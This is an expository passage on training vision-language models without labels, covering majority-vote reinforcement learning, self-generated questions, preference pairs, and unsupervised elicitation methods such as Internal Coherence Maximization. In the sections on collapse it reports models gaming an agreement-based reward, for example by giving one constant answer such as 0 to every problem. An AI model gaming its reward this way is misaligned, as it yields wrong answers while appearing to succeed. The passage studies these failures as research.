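The advantage formula is the same whether the rewards come from gold labels or pseudo-labels: an answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the answers match the pseudo-label, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When six of eight answers agree, the six get +0.58 each and the other two get −1.73. When all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When only two agree and the other six all differ, those two get +1.73 each. Each matching answer therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer answers agree, even though the pseudo-label is then more likely to be wrong.

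GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises it for drifting far from where it started.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, on three sets of mathematics questions with the answers hidden. With the set called MMR1, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.9% on MathVista and from 62.9% to 68.7% on We-Math, another test of mathematics with images. They also trained the model on the same questions with gold labels. Before any of this training, it averaged 49.5% over four tests, and these are its averages afterwards:

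| Training questions | Majority vote | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| GeoQA | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| MMR1 | 53.2% | 53.2% |

Across the three sets, majority-vote training achieved 83% of the gain from gold labels. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on a partly different group of tests, where majority-vote training achieved only about 40% of the gain. Each research team had its own method to promote, so the true figure may lie in between.

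Taking fresh votes during training seems to matter. An older method, LMSI, fine-tunes a model on answers selected by majority vote, without reinforcement learning. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised the average score by half a point at most.

### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of the model's attempts is right with probability p. The majority of five attempts is right with probability

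10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Majority voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. More votes increase both effects, so with 25 attempts the figures are 85% and 15%.

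Majority voting can make pseudo-labels worse than single answers even when the model is right on most attempts overall. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so its single answers are right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over five answers is right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or 58% overall.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of the attempts give the right answer, it will usually win if the wrong answers are scattered, but lose if another 45% make the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra read the letters "cirto" as "Grito" in all three of its attempts, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

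Training then reinforces whichever answer wins the vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions that it rarely answered correctly, and its average score fell from 49.5% to 44.1%, with losses on all four tests. They recommend training on gold labels first, then refining with majority votes. That advice suits a developer who has labels for basic tasks and wants to save money on the rest. It helps less when the questions are too hard for experts to label, because the model may usually be wrong on those questions too.

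### Preference pairs from damaged images

A majority vote works only when answers are short enough to match exactly. Two good descriptions of a street scene will rarely use the same words, so a program can't find the most common answer by counting exact matches.

Some methods have the model produce pairs of answers instead, one of which should be better than the other. Wei and colleagues describe two that need no annotations: SENA (Tan and colleagues, 2025) and STIC (Deng and colleagues, 2024). In STIC, the model produces the preferred answer from the original image with a good prompt, and the rejected answer from a corrupted image or with a bad prompt. Nobody has to compare the two, because the developer knows how the model produced each.

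Both methods train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less so.

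These pairs teach the model to rely on what is in the image. They don't correct mistakes the model makes on a clear image, because those mistakes appear in the preferred answer. They also carry no information about what a reader wants, such as a short description or a cautious one, so they can't replace human preferences.

STIC lowered the average score on Wei and colleagues' four mathematics tests by 0.3 to 0.9 points. However, it was designed to improve image comprehension, so geometry problems may not be a fair test of it.

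### Models that write their own questions

MM-UPT still needs someone to write the questions. In self-evolving methods, the model writes these as well. *VisPlay* starts with about 47,000 images from the web and two copies of one model, a questioner and a reasoner. Each round has two stages:

1. **Train the questioner.** It writes several questions about an image, and the reasoner answers each one repeatedly. If c is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the question earns 1 − |2c − 1|, minus a penalty if it resembles the other questions about that image. GRPO then updates the questioner.
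2. **Train the reasoner.** The questioner writes a new batch. The program keeps only questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75, takes the majority answers as pseudo-labels, and trains the reasoner on them with GRPO.

The questioner gets the full reward of 1 for a question when half of the reasoner's attempts agree, 0.4 when 80% agree, and 0 when all agree. It therefore learns to ask questions that are difficult but not impossible for the reasoner.

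But uncertainty can have other causes. If a photograph shows a puddle that could be water or oil, the reasoner's answers may split evenly, and the questioner gets the maximum reward for a question that nobody could answer from the picture. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* that a majority vote is least reliable on the questions the reasoner is least sure about.

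The reported gains are large but hard to interpret. Over three rounds of training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on seven tests rose from 30.6% to 47.3%. Before training, it scored 32.8% on a yes/no test, where guessing would give about 50%, and 20% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. Scores below chance suggest that the model often failed to answer in a usable form, so part of the gain may come from learning to format its answers.

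For another model, MiMo-VL-7B, the reported average rose from 43.6% to 45.7%, but its seven individual scores average 52.4% before training and 51.3% afterwards, which would be a small loss. When Heakl and colleagues applied the method to three newer Qwen models, the average changed by less than 0.3 points.

Related methods each change one part of the loop. EvoLMM gives the solver a graded reward that depends on how many of five sampled answers agree. MM-Zero aims to start from "zero data", without even a collection of images.

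Wei and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the model writes one new question for each existing image and trains on its majority-vote answers. The model averaged 52.4% across their three data sets, compared with 52.1% when it used the original human-written questions. For mathematics with pictures, reliable answers therefore seem harder to get than good questions.

### How often are the pseudo-labels wrong?

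Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 generated questions against the images. Of the labels that majority voting would have kept for training, 24% were wrong. For a model judge that picked from the same five answers, the figure was 18%.

These rates may not apply to every self-evolving method. The researchers compared the labels with labels from their own method, which computes answers with programs, and chose the questions to cover their own templates. A questioner that targets uncertainty, like the one in *VisPlay*, could easily produce questions with worse labels.

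In *VisPlay*, the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third. An AI model made these estimates, so they are less trustworthy than a human check. The questions also changed each round, and the original model's accuracy on them fell from 39% to 36%. Some of the decline therefore reflects harder questions, which the questioner was trained to produce.

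In the first round, voting produced labels that were 72% accurate on questions the original model answered correctly only 39% of the time. The model's wrong answers must often have been scattered enough for the right one to get the most votes.

The reasoner kept improving even though about two in five labels were wrong by the third round. Its accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 39% before training to 44%, 45.5% and then 49% after successive rounds.

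### Why wrong labels can cancel out

A model can learn from labels with many errors as long as the errors don't all shift it in the same direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this with text models on mathematics problems. Each update combines evidence from a batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, so one wrong label does little damage by itself.

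A short calculation shows why random errors are harmless. Suppose each reward has a probability ε of being flipped from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. An answer whose true reward is r then has an expected reward of

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ε. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the update from gold labels. With 20% of rewards flipped (ε = 0.2), the expected update is 60% as large and in the same direction.

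To test this, the researchers flipped some of the rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting expected update and the one from gold labels, where 1 means the same direction. After they flipped 20% at random, the cosine was still 1, within the margin of error. Flipping the same share by a rule, which selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the gold direction.

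The errors in majority votes behaved like the random errors. The cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five text models. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

The damage from a 24% error rate therefore depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. This is a worry for images, where models do make patterned mistakes. When a model counts too few objects in hundreds of pictures, the wrong labels all reward low counts and can't cancel out. Majority-vote training should work better on geometry problems than on counting, if the model's errors in geometry are scattered. This is only a prediction from Wilson and colleagues' theory, because they did not test images.

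### When agreement replaces accuracy

The best-known failure of this kind of training comes from a text model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among 32 of its own answers to each problem. At first, it improved about as fast as the same model trained on gold labels. On a set of 17,398 difficult problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level that the model trained on gold labels eventually reached, and then collapsed.

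The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because the reward measured only agreement between the model's answers, always giving the same answer would earn the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model answering science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. Every sampled answer was 0, so the model earned the full reward both times.

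The collapse is compatible with the finding that errors cancel, because "always answer 0" pushes the model in the same direction on every problem, and errors like that don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues also analyzed only the first 20 updates, and over nine of those the errors were already building up slightly faster than random ones would. Batch size may matter too. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per update, which gives errors much more room to average out than the 16 Shafayat and colleagues used.

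New problems seem to be part of the cause. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 test problems, it settled on one answer for each problem and stayed accurate. They suggest that with so few problems, the model can reinforce the reasoning behind each majority answer until the votes are unanimous and there is nothing left to reward. With thousands of new problems, giving the same answer to every one becomes the easier way to be consistent.

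Vision-language models have shown milder losses. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVision score from 53.0% to 51.7% and the much weaker Qwen2-VL-2B's from 12.8% to 9.6%. Several other models improved by one or two points.

A developer without gold labels may find it hard to tell healthy training from the start of a collapse. Agreement rose steadily along with accuracy in Wei and colleagues' successful run, but it also rose when Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed and accuracy fell. Sudden jumps in agreement and sudden moves away from the original model are warning signs, but neither measures the model's accuracy.

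### Proposed repairs

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with gold labels. One per cent of the training set, about 170 problems, was enough, and accuracy on several other tests peaked at nearly the same point in training. This helps when labels are expensive, but not when nobody knows the answers.

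They also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training. The labels then stay fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by changing what it agrees on. Training became much more stable, and the results were comparable to those from fresh votes. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the improvement that gold labels would have given in each update.

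The third option was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be selected without gold labels by choosing those with the highest agreement. This delayed the collapse considerably, and the model reached about the same accuracy as one trained with gold labels on the full set. But it leaves out the hard problems, where a developer who wants new abilities most wants the model to improve.

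Wu and colleagues instead added a second opinion. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a judge, which scores each answer for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. The reward is

share of attempts with the same final answer × g(judge's score) − format penalty

where g is a smooth function that goes somewhat above 1 for high scores and somewhat below 1 for low ones. Suppose five of eight attempts say 12 and three say 15, so their shares are 0.625 and 0.375. If g is 0.7 for the first group and 1.3 for the second, the rewards are about 0.44 and 0.49, and the minority answer wins.

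On MathVision and DynaMath, another mathematics test with images, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average by 1.8 points, and the full method raised it by 4.9. The graded share alone added only 0.2 points, so the benefit depends on the judge. The full method also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVision score by half a point, whereas majority voting lowered it.

Freezing the judge stops it from drifting along with the model in training, but doesn't remove the mistakes the two copies shared at the start. For example, a judge that reads "cirto" as "Grito" will approve the same misreading from the model, however carefully it checks.

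Other methods add safeguards, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, before a wrong majority takes over. Co-Rewarding looks for agreement across related questions and uses a teacher that changes slowly. The survey concludes that such safeguards make a model less likely to confirm its own beliefs, but that the reward still depends on the answers the model already gives.

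### Learning from its own failures

A developer with some labels could instead train the model on the questions it got wrong. Qi and Wang (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They generated pairs of yes/no questions from existing annotations of photographs and collected the pairs that the model apparently failed.

They checked 100 of these failures by hand and found that only 45 were clear model errors, 37 had wrong stored labels, and 18 were ambiguous. Selecting failures had raised the share of label errors, as selecting difficult images did in ImageNet-Hard.

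Qi and Wang therefore asked three other AI models to answer each question without seeing the label, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the labels. They tested the effect on 747 pairs that one of them had labelled separately, without selecting for failures:

| Training | Accuracy on these pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| On unchecked failures | 80.8% |
| On checked failures | 92.4% |

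Training on unchecked failures made the model worse than it was before. Wrong labels did much more harm here than in majority-vote training, perhaps because the errors followed a pattern. For example, the model's accuracy on questions that negated something about an absent object fell from 88% to 4%.

Even the checked training had side effects. Accuracy on spatial relations rose from 66.7% to 96.8%, but accuracy on negations fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. Accuracy on a task that involved comparing two images fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, and training on just the general examples that Qi and Wang had mixed in caused a similar drop. A developer who looked only at previously failed questions would have missed these losses, because the model now got 82.8% of those right. That score is also misleading, since a classifier that read the questions without seeing the images could get 73.2%.

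This method still depends on human labels because it starts from human annotations and uses three outside models to check them. Qi and Wang also examined whether the model's own confidence could identify wrong labels. It ranked a wrong label as more doubtful than a sound one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's confidence is therefore somewhat useful for finding wrong labels, but not reliable enough to replace an outside check.

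### New ability or steadier answers?

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts. Training it on its majority answer may raise that to 100%, but sampling the original model enough times and taking the majority vote would already have given the right answer.

To separate the two, we can compare the accuracy of single answers with the accuracy of a vote over many answers. Steadier use of existing ability raises the first figure towards the second. New ability should raise the second as well. Wilson and colleagues measured both on 500 mathematics problems that were not used in training:

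| Gain after training on | Single answers | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Gold labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority-vote labels achieved 90% of the gain from gold labels when the model gave a single answer, but only about a quarter of the gain when it took a majority vote over 64 answers. The model mostly learned to give its most common answer more reliably. This is still useful because generating one answer takes far less compute than generating 64.

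A smaller part of the gain seems new. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems. After training, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have applied something it learned from other problems. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, TTRL, in which the accuracy of a model's 64-answer vote on a mathematics test rose from 66.4% to 85.2% without gold labels.

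These results come from Qwen text models, which improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues was also short and used a single model. It is good evidence that most of the early gain is greater consistency, but it can't show how much a longer run would add, or whether consistency accounts for the same share of the gain with images. MM-UPT's gains on MathVista and We-Math don't settle this, because they measure only how often the model's answers are right, with no comparison to a vote among the original model's answers.

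More consistent answers could still be enough to make a model superhuman on some tasks. If a model's single answers are right 70% of the time, its annotators' labels 75% and its votes 80%, training on the votes could make it more accurate than the annotators without teaching it anything new. Once its single answers are as good as its votes, further improvement has to come from another source.

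## Can a model's knowledge be drawn out without labels?

Developers can sometimes draw out a model's knowledge without labels. On several text tasks, models did about as well with labels they had worked out themselves as with gold labels. With images, one such method came fairly close to gold labels for naming objects, but not for naming colours or counting. These methods tend to fail when the data contain a pattern more conspicuous than the truth, and a developer without gold labels may not notice the failure.

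Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's knowledge without labels. It assumes that a pretrained model may already have the knowledge a task requires, so training only has to get the model to use it. For example, a model pretrained on thousands of captioned photographs of herons and egrets may still answer badly when asked whether a picture shows a heron, because pretraining taught it to continue text rather than answer questions. Training on a few hundred labels would fix this without teaching the model much about birds. If the assumption is right, a developer could convey the task some other way and skip the labels. But this wouldn't work if the model hadn't already learned to tell the birds apart.

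### Labelling a whole data set at once

A majority vote uses only the model's answers to one question, whereas labelling many examples jointly also uses the links between them. Suppose a data set contains two photographs of the same mole, one blurred and one sharp. The model assigns a 55% probability that the mole is benign from the blurred photograph, and a 90% probability that it is malignant from the sharp one. Voting on each photograph separately would label the same mole both benign and malignant.

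Both photographs must have the same label, though. If the two readings are independent and neither diagnosis was likelier beforehand, the odds of malignant to benign are

(0.45 × 0.90) : (0.55 × 0.10) = 0.405 : 0.055

so the mole is malignant with 88% probability. The sharp photograph has corrected the label of the blurred one.

Labels on varied examples can also complement each other, because each one gives the model more information about the task. "Which description is better?" could mean many things, but twenty labelled pairs narrow down the meaning.

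### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues built a method on this idea, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α · Σ log p(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model predicts each label from the others. The second term counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as when two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both marked correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, labelling everything "true" could score well, because a model shown only "true" labels will confidently predict another.

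Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The following model probabilities are invented to show how the score ranks the possible labels when α is 1.

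| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 60% | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| All true | 95% | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| False, true, true, false | 20% | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |

The first set of labels wins because of what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining. Logical consistency alone would not distinguish it from the second set, which reverses every label and also contains no contradictions.

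With thousands of examples, no computer can try every combination of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. It repairs any contradictions this creates.
4. It keeps the new labels if they raise the score. If they lower it by an amount d, it keeps them with probability exp(−d/T).

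T starts at 10 and, by the published formula, falls to about 1 after 5,000 steps. The search therefore has a 37% chance at first of keeping a change that lowers the score by 10 points, and later it almost never keeps one. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. It can also return to an example and relabel it.

### Results on text

Wen and colleagues tested ICM only on text. These are the accuracies of Llama models that used labels from different sources:

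| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one annotator per example) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

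People reached only about 60% on the blog task, so human labels would probably have limited the ability that ICM drew out. On Alpaca, the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's labels thus led to slightly better agreement with people in general than one annotator's labels did, which suggests that the model could already predict fairly well what most people find helpful.

The researchers also tried the method on a production-scale model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained an assistant with that reward model. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from the Claude 4 Opus reward model, so they are not independent human judgments.

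In a direct test, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's 5,000 labels was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. On those parts, the model seems to have learned something new from the human labels.

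### Which ingredients matter?

Much simpler methods work nearly as well as ICM on these tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested ICM's ingredients separately on the same data sets. On the mathematics, TruthfulQA and Alpaca tasks, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was enough alone to close 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many with gold labels. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so most of that gain must come from showing the model what the task looks like.

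The two most useful techniques were bootstrapping, which puts the model's answers from one round into the prompt for the next, and removing contradictions. Together they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The researchers did not optimise mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it.

They also found reasons to discount some of the original results:

- **Leaked answers.** On TruthfulQA, the rule for finding contradictions used the gold labels. If the model was sure about one answer to a question, the rule could reveal the right label for the others.
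- **Weak baselines.** The original prompts ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the model's scores. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no examples at all, against about 65% in the original study, so there was less hidden ability to draw out.
- **Unstable runs.** When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%.

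The size of the data set also matters. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels became roughly 10 points more accurate, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at the larger size. They suggest that the model learns something new in larger training runs. A method that matches fine-tuning on 2,000 gold labels may therefore still fall short of what more gold labels would achieve.

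### Joint inference with images

The best test with images comes from Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. Their objective, which they call joint inference, resembles mutual predictability. For N images in random order, it is

(1/N) Σ log p(answer n | image n, the earlier images and their answers)

averaged over many random batches. When N is 1, this reduces to answering each question separately. In ICM, each label depends on all the others, but here it depends only on the earlier ones, which is cheaper to compute.

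The researchers use this objective in two ways. The first is unsupervised fine-tuning, in which a copy of the model answers each question in a batch and the original model calculates how probable those answers are as a sequence. The copy is then trained to give answers to which the original assigns a higher probability. This method works only when the possible answers form a fixed list and the developer has access to the model's weights.

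The other method, unsupervised in-context learning, changes only the prompt. The model first answers every question separately. In the next round, it answers each question again after seeing other images from the data set, paired with its previous answers about them. The method also works with written answers and with models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface.

Gadetsky and colleagues applied unsupervised fine-tuning to OpenFlamingo, an openly available vision-language model, on five tasks. The last column is calculated from their results:

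| Task | No training | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on gold labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 87.2% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Objects, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 58.0% | 74.1% | 84.9% | 60% |
| Dishes of food (Food101) | 58.4% | 81.0% | 91.5% | 68% |
| Colours (COCO-Color) | 55.8% | 62.0% | 94.5% | 16% |
| Numbers (COCO-Number) | 25.6% | 42.3% | 85.4% | 28% |

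The method closed most of the gap for naming things but little of it for colours and numbers. This may be because OpenFlamingo learned the names of dishes in pretraining but never learned to count well, so there was less knowledge of counting to draw out. Training on gold labels may also have taught the model which numbers and colours are the most common answers in these data sets.

In-context learning produced smaller gains but usually came close to its upper limit, the accuracy reached with gold-labelled examples in the prompt. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 69.0% with its own labels and 69.1% with gold labels. The gap was larger on the number questions, where it reached 36.8% with its own labels and 47.1% with gold labels.

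With GPT-4o, accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 79.0%, compared with 79.5% with gold-labelled examples. On the college-level questions of MMMU, it rose from 66.4% to 68.6%, well below the score of the weakest college seniors. The experiments show that the approach can reduce the need for labels. They do not show that it can draw out knowledge that annotators lack, because Gadetsky and colleagues did not compare any of their image results with human performance.

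The approach can work only if gold-labelled examples in the prompt improve the model's answers, because if those don't help, the model's own labels won't either.

### The case for coherence in theory

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

Σ log₂ p(answer n | the earlier answers)

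If the order of the questions makes no difference, this equals the log probability of the whole set of answers. Its negative is the number of bits that the shortest code based on the model would need to describe them. Under this theory, a set of answers is therefore coherent if it has a short description. For example, "every photograph with a curved yellow beak shows the same species" is shorter than a list of unrelated labels.

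In their example, there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 70% is divided equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or some other sauce and the fries get ketchup or some other sauce. Considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries, in each case by 35% to 30%. But the probability of mustard and ketchup together is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent, at 1.74 bits against 2.51, where lower is more coherent.

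The example also shows a drawback of choosing the most coherent set of answers. That set is the most likely to be entirely right, but another set may get more answers right on average. Guessing mayonnaise twice gets an average of 0.6 answers right, while guessing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7.

The theory connects to accuracy through a bound on how much less accurate a set of answers can be overall than on N labelled examples. The bound grows with the length of the answers' description and shrinks as N grows. The printed formula seems to have a sign error, since it gives a tighter bound when one demands more confidence. With the sign corrected, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe could still, at 95% confidence, be 32 percentage points less accurate overall than on 1,000 labelled examples.

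Qiu and colleagues also prove that coherence is the best measure of its kind when the pretrained model is the closest available approximation to the process that generates correct answers. This result depends on strong assumptions:

- The order of examples must not matter, which is only approximately true of real models.
- The guarantee covers extremely unlikely worst cases. For a 100-bit set of answers, their probability would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not hold.
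- The proof combines coherence with accuracy on labelled examples. That coherence alone would do as well is a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument.

The theory predicts two kinds of failure. First, if a developer optimises coherence over many examples from a narrow subject that pretraining barely covered, the possible loss of accuracy has no limit. This is worrying for new kinds of medical scan, where labels are scarce partly because few people have written about the images. Second, if the model's standard for a good answer differs slightly from what people want, accuracy may hardly suffer, but the harm to alignment can be arbitrarily large because optimisation keeps moving the model in the slightly wrong direction.

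The supporting experiments are small and use text. When a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying it requires gold labels. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed, so the researchers mixed in samples generated without the revised answers in the prompt.

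Another experiment supports judging answers jointly. When a very small judge model read solutions separately, it assigned higher probabilities to deceptive ones by GPT-5 than to honest ones. A score based on how well solutions to about five related problems fitted together was higher for the honest ones. GPT-5 was told to write the deceptive solutions, so the signal may be weaker for unintentional mistakes.

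### When the data are less convenient

Most of these tests used data sets on which unsupervised elicitation is most likely to work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested bootstrapped prompting and several probes, which are used to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates true claims from false ones. They used only text tasks and did not test ICM or any fine-tuning.

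Methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels may pick up a conspicuous feature other than truth. In one test, each mathematics problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a professor had endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more conspicuous to the model.

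The researchers asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The wording of the question was not enough to make the methods label the statements by correctness.

The same thing could happen with images. As an illustration, not an experiment, take 200 photographs of moles, half of them malignant. A family doctor has drawn a ring around 100 moles that looked suspicious, and 60 of those are malignant. The model can tell malignant from benign moles fairly well, but it can see the rings almost perfectly. Suppose it gives each label a probability of 85%, in view of the others, when the labels follow its own diagnoses, and 99% when they follow the rings. The mutual predictability scores are

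200 × log 0.85 = −32.5 for the diagnoses

200 × log 0.99 = −2.0 for the rings

The method produces labels that follow the rings, although such labels are only 60% accurate. Checking for contradictions doesn't help if every photograph of a ringed mole shows the ring, because the labels then agree across photographs. The method draws out the doctor's opinion even though the model has a better diagnosis available.

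Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on unbalanced data by having them rank sequences of computer commands by how likely they were to be malicious. They measured the chance that a malicious sequence ranked above a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples exceeded 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy labelled statements reached 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Imbalance does not always reduce performance, since some probes did as well or better on mathematics when all the training solutions were wrong.

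Gadetsky and colleagues' fine-tuning method may be especially exposed to this problem. To stop the model from giving the same answer to everything, they add a reward of

−10 × Σ q(y) log q(y)

where q(y) is the average probability that the model gives to answer y across the data set. For two possible answers, this is 6.9 when both are equally common and 0.6 when one makes up 99% of the total. On a set of scans in which 1% show a tumour, the reward would push the model to find tumours in many healthy patients. The researchers balanced the labels in their text experiments, so those results don't reveal how much damage this would do.

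Some questions have no objective answer, and others are beyond the model's knowledge. Ideally, a method would give both kinds middling scores. Canavan and colleagues tested the first kind by mixing mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, then comparing how widely the scores varied on each. Their measure would approach 100% if a method was confident only about mathematics, and would be 50% if it treated both alike. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. A vision-language model might similarly be confident that a puddle is water when the photograph can't show whether it is oil.

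The researchers tried two remedies. One combined many probes, in the hope that at least some detected truth. This helped with the political statements, where every method except combinations of one type of probe followed political leaning more than correctness. The other added training on easy labelled examples to the unsupervised objective. Both sometimes improved the results, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges.

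A developer would also struggle to detect these failures. In the mole example, the labels are consistent, balanced and highly predictable, just as good labels would be. Someone would have to know the diagnoses of a few moles to discover that the labels tracked the rings instead.

### Why coherence cannot choose a preference

Coherence can help find the truth because facts are connected, as when two photographs show the same mole. Preferences also have to be consistent with each other, but many different sets of preferences meet that requirement. Suppose one person always prefers the shorter of two image descriptions, and another always prefers the longer. Each person's choices are consistent, and a model could predict any one of them from that person's other choices. Nothing in the descriptions or images shows which person the developer wants to serve.

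The method has to rely on the concepts that are most salient in the model after pretraining. It worked on Alpaca, where the model's learned concept of a helpful reply was close to what most people want, but failed for an imaginary reader who liked poems about the sun.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgments, where the same limit holds. If a model has learned several moral outlooks from its training text, maximising coherence may select the one that is easiest to predict, which may not be the one people would endorse.

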